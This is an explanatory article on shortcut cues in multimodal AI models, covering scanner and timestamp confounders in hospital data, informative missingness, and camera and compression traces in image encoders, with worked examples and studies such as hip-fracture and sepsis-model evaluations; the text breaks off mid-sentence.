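# Shortcut cues in the added inputs of multimodal AI models

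## What a shortcut cue in an added input is

A multimodal AI model takes in more than one kind of input, or *modality*. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) lists images, video, audio and text, and models in hospitals, cars and factories also receive tables of records and sensor readings. Usually one modality, the *main input*, should carry the evidence for the answer, such as the X-ray when the task is to find a fracture or the picture when the task is to answer a question about it. Any other input, such as the patient's age, the time of the scan, a doctor's note or a car's speed, is an *auxiliary modality*.

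Developers add inputs because extra information often helps, but it can help in a way that nobody intended. A *shortcut cue* is a signal that predicts the answer in the available data but isn't the evidence the task is about. Suppose a hospital X-rays its most urgent patients in bed, with a portable machine. A record of which machine took the picture then predicts illness, and a model that receives the record can score well even if it reads X-rays poorly. The machine is a *confounder*, a variable associated with both the input (it changes how the picture looks) and the answer (it is used on sicker patients). *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends reserving the word for a common cause of both. Under that definition, the confounder is the patient's condition, which affects both the choice of machine and the diagnosis.

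Medical studies often report a model's skill as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly drawn sick patient higher than a randomly drawn healthy one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect separation. A shortcut cue can produce a high AUC on patients from the same hospital. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed work from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

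### Where the idea comes from

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in front of German audiences in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to movements his trainer made without knowing it. Hans stopped answering correctly when he could not see a human face.

A lesser-known animal story is closer to the multimodal case, because the animals used a different sense from the one the experimenters meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be using subtle differences of colour, which rats can barely see. The story is an anecdote, based on a colleague's recollection from the early 1990s.

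*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports shortcut cues in two image classifiers, which it compared on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local image features statistically. Both recognised horses well. The researchers then traced each decision back to the pixels that had contributed to it. The network used the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a kind of watermark. Cutting the tag out greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The tag did not affect the deep network,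 but that network recognised some aeroplanes by the strips of plain blue that preprocessing had added at the image borders.

Geirhos and colleagues generalized from such cases, defining a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, a simple fully connected network was trained on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the positions varied. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the training pictures, and nothing in those pictures showed that shape was the intended rule. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes position hard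 to use.

### Three places where a cue can sit

The cue may be in a separate input. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of multimodal learning, cites sarcasm-detection models that exploited canned laughter on the soundtrack. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions film posters whose colours predict the genre. A question about a picture is also a separate input, and a model can score well from its wording alone.

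The cue may instead be a trace inside the main input. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify hospital systems from chest X-rays, for instance by a metal token that one hospital placed on its scans. The detector could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. Some traces are invisible to a viewer. Vision models are sensitive to camera parameters and JPEG quality, which *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) attributes to photographers often capturing certain subjects under similar conditions.

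Finally, a cue can come from the file or from how someone assembled the dataset. Examples include a header field, a numbering scheme, and an answer that is correct more often than the others. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical picture questions, lists source metadata and regularities in the answers among its channels for cues, along with question text, devices and marks on the image.

The same information can reach a model by several of these routes. The type of scanner may be a column in a table, a noise pattern in the pixels and a tag in the file header, so deleting the column may not remove the cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring, where Amazon's experimental tool for ranking résumés inferred applicants' gender from the names of women's colleges, even when the applicants' own names were not included.

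Better data collection removes only some cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so even a perfect sample of bird photographs would preserve that correlation. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected.

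### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, though a study of hip fractures found a similar pattern in real hospital records. Half the patients are sick. Staff use a portable scanner for 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and a fixed scanner for the rest. The image contains a finding that is positive in 80% of the sick and negative in 80% of the healthy. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the finding is independent of the scanner.

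The weight of each observation is its log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how much more common it is among the sick than among the healthy:

- portable scanner: ln(0.9/0.2) = +1.50
- fixed scanner: ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08
- positive finding: ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39
- negative finding: ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39

Half the patients are sick, so the starting balance is zero, and independence means the weights add. A positive total makes "sick" the better answer. The totals below come from unrounded weights.

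| Scanner | Finding | Total | Sick per 1,000 | Healthy per 1,000 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | Positive | +2.89 | 360 | 20 | Sick |
| Portable | Negative | +0.12 | 90 | 80 | Sick |
| Fixed | Positive | −0.69 | 40 | 80 | Healthy |
| Fixed | Negative | −3.47 | 10 | 320 | Healthy |

The best possible classifier follows the scanner in every row. It is right for 360 + 90 + 80 + 320 = 850 of 1,000 patients, or 85%. The image finding alone gives 80%, so a developer who adds the scanner field sees accuracy rise by five percentage points and keeps the field. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its auditing method with the same problem, a scanner-driven model that is more accurate than a sound one.

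At a new hospital where scanner use is unrelated to disease, the classifier still labels everyone scanned on the portable machine sick and everyone else healthy. It is now right 50% of the time, whatever the share of portable scans, while predictions from the image finding alone would still be right 80% of the time. The AUC falls less, from 0.93 to 0.65 if the new hospital uses the portable machine for half its patients, because the classifier still uses the finding to rank patients within each scanner group.

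All this holds only if the finding is fairly weak. If the finding were right more than eight times in nine, its weight would exceed 2.08 and the best classifier would follow the image in every row.

### Why training favours the easy cue

The learning in that example worked as intended. The scanner was the better predictor, so any method that maximises accuracy on the first hospital's data will use it. Real networks also rely on easy cues even when those cues are worse predictors.

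In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was less reliable but larger in amplitude, then compared trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier. Some reliance on the shortcut is optimal when the two features are correlated, so only the excess counts as bias. When the shortcut's amplitude was large enough, the networks relied on it even though it was less predictive. Linear models were relatively unbiased, a single nonlinear hidden layer introduced the bias, and more depth increased it. The effect also appeared in a standard image network when the shortcut was a bigger object in the picture.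 A yes-or-no field in a patient record is presumably about as available as a feature can be, whereas a hairline fracture takes many layers of processing to extract.

Networks learn shortcuts partly because training works by reducing error. Once an easy cue accounts for most of the examples, little error remains to push the network towards anything harder. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a version of this for a small mathematical model, in which the spurious feature competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it.

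*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits an older experiment by Shah and colleagues that used something close to a small multimodal model. Each example joined a handwritten digit (0 or 1) to a photograph (car or truck), and both halves predicted the label perfectly. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not change this. The 2026 work finds networks that use the photograph by treating the top-ranked components of the networks' spectral dynamics as the most important features. Networks can therefore learn the harder solution, but ordinary training tends to miss it.

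Whether more data helps depends on how much about the labels the cue leaves unexplained. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as minimizing the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels given the rule. A more complex rule is therefore preferred only when it saves more bits on the labels than it takes to describe the added complexity. In the scanner example, using the image finding as well as the scanner field saves about 0.145 bits per patient. If the rule for reading the image took 10,000 extra bits to describe, the savings would match that after roughly 69,000 patients. Without the scanner field, the image finding would save 0.278 bits per patient and need only about 36,000 patients, so the cue nearly doubles the data required.

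*PerturBot* (2026), a study of robot control, describes an extreme case in which cues are so reliable in successful demonstrations that the intended evidence adds no information once the cue is known. More demonstrations of the same kind may then not help at all. Kasetty and colleagues also warn that a larger dataset can do harm, because it can let a model learn unreliable cues that were too complex to learn from less data.

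### When the same variable is legitimate evidence

Whether the scanner field is a shortcut depends on the task. For a hospital forecasting how many intensive care beds it will need next week, the use of a portable machine is good evidence. It becomes a shortcut when the task is to decide whether the X-ray shows disease. Similarly, in the bird survey, the water behind a bird is irrelevant to a classifier of anatomy but is exactly what a classifier of habitat should use.

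Age is harder to classify as a shortcut. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) observe that age affects both the risk of many diseases and how the image looks, so a model may have good reason to use it. They therefore count age as a shortcut only where its influence makes the model less fair across age groups without considerably improving its performance. This definition is workable, but users must decide how much improvement is considerable.

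Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined how 287 papers used the term. About 44% appealed to whether a correlation generalises to new data, 36% to whether it is relevant to the task, 28% to whether it does harm and 18% to whether a human would use it, with some papers using more than one test. These tests can conflict. In a hospital that never changes its scanning routine, a cue from the scanner will generalise to next year's patients even though it has nothing to do with reading the image. Someone therefore has to state the task and where the model will run, because correlations in the data are not enough to decide whether a cue is spurious.

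### Encoding and reliance

A model may not encode a cue that is present in its data, and it may encode a cue without relying on it. *Cue encoding* means that someone can read the cue out of the model's internal representation, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen model's internal features. *Cue reliance* means that changing the cue changes the model's output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states formally that a probe can recover a variable M from some models even though setting M to any of its values leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) = P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)).

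Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* how a probe can recover a patient's race from a model that may not use it for diagnosis. A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from the layer before it. One set of weights may produce the diagnosis, and a very different set may produce race. A probe learns its own weights, so its success shows only that the features contain information about race.

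A model can encode a patient attribute without relying on it much for its predictions. Brown and colleagues trained chest X-ray models on data with and without a strong link between age and disease, and compared models that encoded age about equally well. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained without the link, and by 47% in those trained with it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed the linear trace of 24 patient attributes, one at a time, from the features of six models and retrained the disease classifiers. Sex was the easiest attribute to read out, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the disease AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read out, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the disease AUC by 0.018. The test measures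 only linear use, because a small nonlinear network could still recover sex after the removal. Heart failure also changes what a chest X-ray shows, so its larger effect does not prove that the models used it as a shortcut.

Probes can also flag a cue that the model does not use. Rane and colleagues trained a skin cancer classifier on pictures without a certain microscope artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on the artefact. They then pasted the artefact into the pictures they used for the audit. The early layers encoded it, as they would any visible pattern, and the later layers filtered it out. But as the researchers tied the artefact more closely to melanoma in the audit pictures, the linear probe assigned it more importance, up to 12% of the total across all the concepts they tested.

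Measured reliance also depends on which output the tester records. In the scanner example, switching the scanner always flips the best classifier's diagnosis. Switching the image finding never flips it, but for a patient on the portable machine it moves the probability of disease from 53% to 95%. A tester who recorded only diagnoses would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored the image.

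## Hospital records and timestamps

A hospital record describes both the patient's body and the decisions staff made. A doctor who suspects something serious may order a blood test in the middle of the night, mark an X-ray request urgent or send the patient to a particular machine, and each decision is recorded. Researchers call these entries *process variables*, as opposed to measurements of the body such as a blood count. They predict illness because a clinician has already seen the patient and become concerned, so a model that receives them with a scan can score well by relying on the clinician's suspicion.

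The amount of data in a patient's record can indicate how sick the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Anaesthetists grade physical health on a scale where class 1 means healthy and class 4 means severe, life-threatening disease. Patients in class 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1.

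### The hour of a blood test

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared how well the results and the timing of laboratory tests predict whether a patient will be alive three years later. It covered 272 types of test, using the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year between 2005 and 2006. For each type of test, one model used the result, meaning the value and any flag that marked it as high or low. Another used the timing, meaning the hour and weekday of the order and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type, if there was one. Both models also included age, sex and race.

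The timing of a white blood cell test can suggest a different prognosis from its result. An abnormal count usually indicates a problem, such as an infection if it is high or failing bone marrow if it is low. Yet only 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors seldom order a blood test at 4 a.m. unless the patient is already ill. Survival varied even more with the time since the previous test. It was 78.9% after a normal count taken less than a day after the last one, but above 95% after an abnormal count in patients who had gone at least a year without the test. Most early-morning tests are done on hospital wards, and controlling for the setting explained some, but not all, of the link between hour and survival.

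For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), having the test on record was associated with whether the patient survived, whatever the result. Patients with the test on record were usually less likely to survive. For 22 tests they were more likely to, because doctors order tests such as cholesterol and prostate tests at routine check-ups.

Agniel and colleagues compared timing with results directly and found that timing was the better predictor for 118 of 174 tests, or 68%. They could build models from two consecutive tests for 210 of the 272 types, and for 36 of those neither the timing nor the result improved on age, sex and race, which left 174. For 127 of the 174, a model with both timing and result did better than either alone, so the results still added information. With readmission within 30 days as the outcome, timing was the better predictor for 56 of 70 tests. A correction to *Biases in electronic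 health record data*, published in October 2018, changed only the vertical axis of the graph of survival by hour, which should have run from 0.6 to 1.0.

The models were deliberately crude, and timing might add less to one that also included diagnoses and medication. Some blood values also rise and fall over the day, so part of what the hour predicts could be biological. Still, the study is evidence against treating timestamps as harmless administrative details.

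### Hip fractures with and without the X-ray

A multimodal model can rely on process variables instead of the image. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. About 3% had a fracture. Each image came with five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 process variables, including the department, the scanner, the order's priority and the wait before the scan. The researchers used only variables that staff would know when taking the image, so a model could not exploit, for example, how quickly a radiologist read it afterwards.

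A network trained on everyday photographs converted each image into 2,048 numbers, which were then compressed to ten. A logistic regression, which assigns a weight to each input, then predicted fracture from the ten numbers, the record fields, or both.

The image alone gave an AUC of 0.78, the patient variables alone 0.79, and the process variables alone 0.89. The model using only process variables is a *cue-only baseline*, meaning a model that receives only the suspected cue. Adding the image to the process variables brought no improvement. Image, patient and process variables together reached 0.91, so a model could have predicted fractures at this hospital almost as well without the X-rays.

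Adding the image somewhat improved the model that used both patient and process variables, which scored 0.87 without it. But process variables alone scored 0.89 despite containing less information, so differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence that one of these models is better than another.

Dropping the record fields and keeping only the image model, which scored 0.78, may not remove the shortcuts. The same image features also predicted all 19 patient and process variables, including the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, so the image-only model could also be using the hospital's routines through traces in the pixels.

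### What matching removed

Badgeley and colleagues tested the same image-only model on a *matched test set*, a set of patients chosen so that the suspected cue no longer differs between the answer classes. Their original test set had 5,970 radiographs, 207 of which showed a fracture. They kept all 207 and picked one control, a radiograph without a fracture, for each.

The researchers picked controls at random for a baseline. For the matched sets, they calculated how much each fracture patient differed from each possible control using Gower's method, which scores the difference on each variable from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. The score for a categorical variable is 0 if the two patients match and 1 if they don't, and the score for a numeric variable is the difference between their values divided by the variable's range. The researchers then matched each fracture patient with the most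 similar unused control. They did this three times, using a longer list of variables each time.

| Variables used for matching | AUC of the image-only model |
|---|---|
| None (random controls) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and process variables | 0.52 |

In the random set, the controls tended to be younger and were less likely to have had a fall. The average age was 67, compared with 75 after matching on age and sex. A model could rank many fractures above controls just by recognising an elderly patient or the machine that emergency staff use. In the last set, the controls were also old, had often fallen, and had gone through similar departments and scanners. The fracture was the main remaining difference, and the model couldn't detect it. The 95% confidence interval for the final AUC was 0.46 to 0.58, which includes the chance value of 0.5.

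Matching on age and sex alone hardly changed the score, so a developer who checked only those two variables would have found nothing wrong. Adding pain, falls and body mass index to the matching lowered the score to 0.67. It also evened out the odds of fracture between the two busiest scanners, although the scanner was not yet a matching variable. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that staff triage patients differently according to their symptoms, and that the choice of scanner then reflects that triage.

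The invented hospital from the previous section gives a sense of how severe a fall to 0.52 is. Its best classifier used both the scanner and a real finding in the image, and had an AUC of 0.93. If 90% of both the healthy and the sick patients in the test set had been scanned on the portable machine, its AUC would be 0.75, because the finding would still help somewhat. A classifier that used only the scanner would fall to exactly 0.5.

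Matching may also have made the X-rays themselves harder to read. An elderly patient who has fallen but has no fracture could have arthritis or an old injury, which makes the X-ray more confusing than a healthy 40-year-old's. That might explain part of the drop, though a competent fracture detector should still beat chance on such patients. This detector was handicapped by having only 572 fractures to learn from, images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and labels that software had inferred from radiologists' notes. The experiment is good evidence that a weak image model will rely on cues from hospital routine, but much poorer evidence about what a strong one would do.

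Badgeley and colleagues also checked a strong hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, Australia, using its test data. Its AUC was 0.99 both with random controls and after full matching. The Adelaide model had learned from twice as many images as Badgeley's own model and, because 12% of them showed fractures, roughly eight times as many fractures. People had checked part of the labelling. One network cropped each image around the hip joint, which removed the edges where non-medical traces often appear, and a second network examined the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

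The retest was less demanding because the Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on. Some unrecorded feature of care could still have differed between the two groups, but to produce an AUC of 0.99 alone, it would have had to separate them almost perfectly. The simpler explanation is that the model detected the fractures. The Australian patients all came from an emergency department, while the New York patients were a mix of emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients, so the Australian data probably had less variation in routine care for a model to exploit.

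### Counting the same evidence twice

If the New York model made decisions by itself, its use of hospital routine might do little harm there, because the routine does predict fractures. But a clinician who believes the score comes from the X-ray alone will add the patient's age, the fall and the urgent referral to it as separate evidence, although the model has already used them.

In the invented hospital, a patient with a positive finding is scanned on the fixed machine. The machine contributes −2.08 to the log-odds and the finding +1.39, so the classifier correctly puts the chance of disease at one in three. A radiologist believes this score reflects only the image and knows that colleagues send their sickest patients to the portable machine. The radiologist therefore subtracts another 2.08, which lowers the estimate to about 6%. Counting the machine twice can also make the estimate too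 high. A patient with a negative finding on the portable machine has a 53% chance of disease, but the same mistake raises the estimate to 84%.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a clinician with a naive Bayes model, which combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. When it combined the image model's prediction with the patient variables, it reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that had learned from both together. With process variables included, the figures were 0.90 and 0.91. Double counting therefore lowered the AUC only slightly here, and adding the image score still improved on the clinical data alone. However, AUC only measures how well a model ranks patients, so it can miss the kind of overconfidence in the example above.

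Radiologists also misuse some added information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The predictions helped when the AI was confident but did harm when it was uncertain.

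The statistical model that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour included two errors on their part. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own information. The researchers show mathematically that the second error can make assistance harmful, while the first alone cannot. The AI in this experiment saw only the X-ray, so the overlap between its information and the radiologists' probably came mostly from looking at the same image. An AI that also picks up the referral or the choice of scanner would add to that overlap in a way the radiologist is even less likely to notice.

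### Tests that nobody ordered

An empty field is also a process variable. *Informative missingness* means that the absence of a measurement predicts the outcome, usually because someone decided that the measurement wasn't necessary. Badgeley and colleagues, for example, had no department recorded for 8,005 radiographs. In the records they prepared for the multimodal models, they entered "(Missing)" as a separate category wherever such a field was blank, which allowed a model to learn from the fact that the value was missing.

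In *Preserving Informative Presence*, a 2025 study of a hospital early warning score, a model with five vital signs and the patient's age predicted deterioration with an AUC of 0.831. Adding one yes-or-no field for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised the AUC to 0.849. The full warning system assumes that an unmeasured value is normal, and it performed worse when statistical estimates of the missing values replaced that assumption. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity*, which examines the same system, justifies the assumption on the grounds that staff skipped the test because they suspected no abnormality.

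The gain can be larger when the missing test is specific to the disease. *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis* (2026) added indicators of missing values to three models, whose AUCs rose from 0.754 to 0.841, from 0.740 to 0.836 and from 0.797 to 0.822. The influential indicators included those for AFP and PIVKA-II, two blood markers of liver cancer. Cirrhosis greatly raises the risk of liver cancer, so doctors presumably order these markers more often when they already believe a patient has cirrhosis. If so, part of the improvement comes from inferring the doctors' diagnosis from the tests they ordered.

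Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on almost nothing but clinicians' actions. They used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. A bill lists an electrocardiogram or a blood culture but gives no results. Their model predicted death in hospital from patient and provider details and first-day charges, with an AUC of 0.89. A published model that had full medical records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory values, reached 0.95. The corresponding AUCs were 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission, and 0.82 and 0.86 for a long stay. The published model came from different patients at only two hospitals, so the gaps are approximate. Even so, a developer whose model has access to physiological data and scores 0.89 can't assume that it is using those data.

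Whole modalities can also be missing. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) treats the pattern of which data exist for a patient as an input, because the pattern reflects decisions such as whether to order imaging or write detailed notes. Its method uses the pattern to help predict readmission, intensive care and death, and outperformed 13 alternatives on two large collections of hospital records. That comparison tested the method as a whole and didn't isolate the pattern's contribution.

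Smaller imaging projects can include such a cue unintentionally. In *Hierarchical Multimodal Fusion of Multi-Sequence MRI and Clinical Metadata*, Aşık, Yazıcı and colleagues (2026) built a classifier of shoulder tendon tears from the scans of 199 patients. Its inputs also included the year of the scan and whether the record listed the shoulder as right, left or unspecified, as it was for 69 patients. If staff left that field blank more often for patients with tears, or if the tears came disproportionately from one year, a network could use either pattern to predict tears. The researchers warn that metadata can encode local practice, patterns of missing data and referral bias.

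Missing data does not always work this way. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* (2026) found no association between missing values and five-year survival in its breast cancer data. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) notes that a missing cholesterol test among people who use these drugs may reflect fragmented care rather than low risk. A model that assumed a normal value for the missing test would be falsely reassuring about people who rarely see a doctor, and the researchers left such tests out of their model.

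### Prediction or repetition

Whether a process variable is fair evidence depends a good deal on when the prediction is made. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested a widely used model from the records company Epic that is supposed to warn staff before a patient develops sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model's inputs include whether the patient has received antibiotics. The researchers applied it to 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, and varied only the time after which they ignored its scores.

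The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test by that point. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first such order, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. About 5% of the alerts at that stage were for patients who developed sepsis, which is no better than picking patients at random, since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis.

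Some of this decline occurs because less data of any kind is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without current orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's, which suggests that the Epic model had depended more on clinicians' actions. The result applies to an old version of the Epic model. Epic told TechTarget in 2026 that studies of its sepsis prediction had largely examined first-generation models, and that researchers had since validated the current one at four health systems.

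The task also matters, as it did for the portable machine. Agniel and colleagues suggest that researchers with claims data, which often lack test results, could infer which results were abnormal from how soon someone repeated the test. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues make a related distinction between diagnosis and prognosis. A patient's disease does not generally depend on what the doctor believes, so a diagnostic model should assess the patient directly. A prognosis already assumes a certain standard of care, and the patient's care partly determines the outcome.

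Even for prognosis, a model that relies on test orders can mislead the doctor who placed them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who suspects a disease with a poor outlook and orders a test for it. The result is normal and the doctor rules the disease out, but the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then order more tests to find the reason for the prediction. Those orders could raise the predicted risk further, although nothing about the patient has changed.

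Researchers disagree about whether to give models explicit indicators of missing data. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (2025) notes that the indicators often improve accuracy, but that clinicians who know that ordering a test affects the score may start to order differently. Habits change anyway, so someone has to keep monitoring and revising the model. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites an argument by Sperrin and colleagues that a predictive model should perform well on the incomplete data it will receive, which favours training it with the same gaps. The choice depends mostly on how stable the gaps are. Sperrin's argument is strong for a model that stays in the hospital where it was trained, but weak for one sold to hundreds of hospitals with different routines. Agniel and colleagues thought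 that a survival model built on their own data might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied it.

Process data can also be useful because it reflects the clinician's judgement. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose comparing two models, one given only the doctor's actions and the other given only the scan. If the doctor's actions after a CT scan of the lungs imply low risk but the image model reports a probable blood clot, either the doctor has missed something or the image model is wrong, and someone should look at the scan again. The comparison works only if the image model has not learned to recognise the doctor's decisions from the scan.

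## Scanner and camera traces in the pixels

As the hip fracture study showed, deleting the scanner field from a patient's record doesn't remove the scanner's traces from the image. Ordinary photographs have the same problem. Cameras write their make and settings, such as exposure time, into the file as *Exif tags*. These tags are easy to remove, but removing them leaves any traces of the camera in the pixels.

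JPEG compression, for example, leaves traces of its settings in the pixels. The format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, more coarsely at lower quality settings. This rounding leaves faint regularities throughout the picture, which people rarely notice at high quality settings. Many files also use *chroma subsampling*, which stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, for example one colour value for every four pixels.

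Sharpening leaves a different trace by increasing the contrast at every edge. A common method computes α × original + (1 − α) × blurred for every pixel, where α sets the strength and therefore affects how much contrast each edge gains. With α = 2, if a pixel on the dark side of an edge has brightness 100 and blurring raises it to 120, the sharpened value is 2 × 100 − 120 = 80. If a pixel on the bright side has brightness 200 and blurring lowers it to 180, the sharpened value is 220. The sensor also leaves a trace, because a high ISO setting amplifies noise along with light.

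### Measuring the traces

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 visual encoders. A visual encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Many vision-language models process images with such an encoder, often one trained, like OpenAI's CLIP, to match pictures to captions. *Invisible Shortcuts*, an August 2026 follow-up by an overlapping team, uses the same tests and summarises the results in two measures.

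*Metadata prediction* (MP) measures cue encoding. The researchers train a linear probe on the frozen encoder's features to identify a setting, such as the compression level, and test it on new pictures:

MP = correctly identified settings / all test pictures

*Semantic prediction distraction* (SPD) measures cue reliance. It uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test picture according to the labelled pictures whose features are most similar. For each test picture, the researchers process the labelled pictures in two ways. In the "pos-same" arrangement, pictures of the correct class have the same compression as the test picture and all others have a different one, so the trace favours the right answer. The "neg-same" arrangement is the reverse. If A is the classifier's accuracy,

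SPD (processing) = |A(pos-same) − A(neg-same)|

Nobody can change the camera after taking a photograph, so Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The encoder receives one photograph and has to find its partner in a collection. R is the share of searches in which the partner comes out on top. The other photographs in the collection come either from the same type of camera as the query or from the other type:

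SPD (camera) = |R(same) − R(different)|

An SPD of zero means the trace had no net effect on accuracy. *Invisible Shortcuts* reports an MP of 37.3% for six compression settings, where chance is 17%, in a ResNet50, a standard image network, trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection. The network's SPD is 2.7 percentage points, so it relies only a little on compression even though it encodes a good deal about it.

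Other encoders are much more sensitive. In tests by Ramos and colleagues, the best encoders trained on captions identified compression, sharpening and resizing more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% by chance for compression and 33% for the other two. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, generally did worst. The researchers suspected this was because self-supervised training uses heavily recoloured and blurred copies of each picture. When they trained a caption-based encoder with similar distortions, the processing traces became much harder to read. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the caption-based encoder SigLIP encodes relatively little about compression even though it was trained without such distortions.

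Identifying the camera is harder to test fairly. People photograph different subjects with different cameras, so a probe might guess the camera from the subject. Ramos and colleagues therefore hid the central 95% of each picture and used different photographers for training and testing. Every caption-based encoder still identified the manufacturer with more than 20% accuracy, and some with more than 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers.

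A conventional robustness test would have missed most of the effect on classification. When all the labelled pictures had one setting and the test picture had another, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. Accuracy changed a lot only when the setting correlated with the class, and then only for some encoders and some kinds of processing. Compression had the biggest effect. Similarly, in the search task, an encoder could find the right photograph almost every time when the alternatives came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the query.

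### Why encoders learn them

*Invisible Shortcuts* proposes that encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict the labels or captions in the training data. To measure how strongly a setting and a label go together, it uses *Cramér's V*, which is 0 when two categorical variables are unrelated and 1 when the association is perfect. For n pictures in a table with r rows and c columns, the standard formula is

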